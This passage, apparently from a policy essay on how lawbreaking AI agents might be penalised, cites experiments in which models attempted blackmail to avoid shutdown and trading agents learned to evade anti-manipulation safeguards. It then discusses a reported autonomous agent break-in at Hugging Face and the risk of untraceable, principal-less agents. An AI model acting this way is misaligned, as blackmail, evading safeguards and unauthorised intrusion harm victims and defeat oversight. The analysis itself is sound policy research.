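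### What the experiments have measured

Experiments show that some AI systems will break rules, but they show much less about what happens to those systems afterward. Arbel and colleagues cite work by Lynch and colleagues in which AI models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* cites Wang and Wellman (2020) on how trading agents might learn to evade safeguards against market manipulation.

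These results are a reason to take unconstrained agents seriously, but they do not measure the penalty for lawbreaking, because that requires other parties who can find out about a violation and stop dealing with the agent. A useful experiment would give identical agents the same tasks and money, let only some of them break the rules, and vary how often buyers and lenders learned of the violations. It could then compare the agents' profits and count the losses of the people they harmed.

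### Tracing the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hadfield and colleagues report that the agents carried out the attack autonomously and that it was eventually traced to OpenAI.

The agents had a registered principal, so the case is closer to off-the-books hiring than to an illegal business. But if an agent attacks without orders from anyone at the company, nobody there compares the gain with the expected loss. The threat of exclusion can then work only in advance, by giving the company a reason to train and supervise its agents more carefully.

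A company that is found to be behind an attack is cut off only if banks, suppliers and customers then refuse to deal with it. A registered company could face lawsuits or official inquiries and still keep all of them. One incident cannot show how banks and customers would treat a smaller company, or one that had ordered the attack.

Future attacks may be harder to trace. Hadfield and colleagues warn that a malicious owner could hide its involvement, and that agents with no principal might run on poorly monitored computers. Victims would then have nobody to sue. Untraced attacks are also missing from lists of known incidents, so those lists probably overstate how often investigators can trace a lawbreaking agent to a principal.
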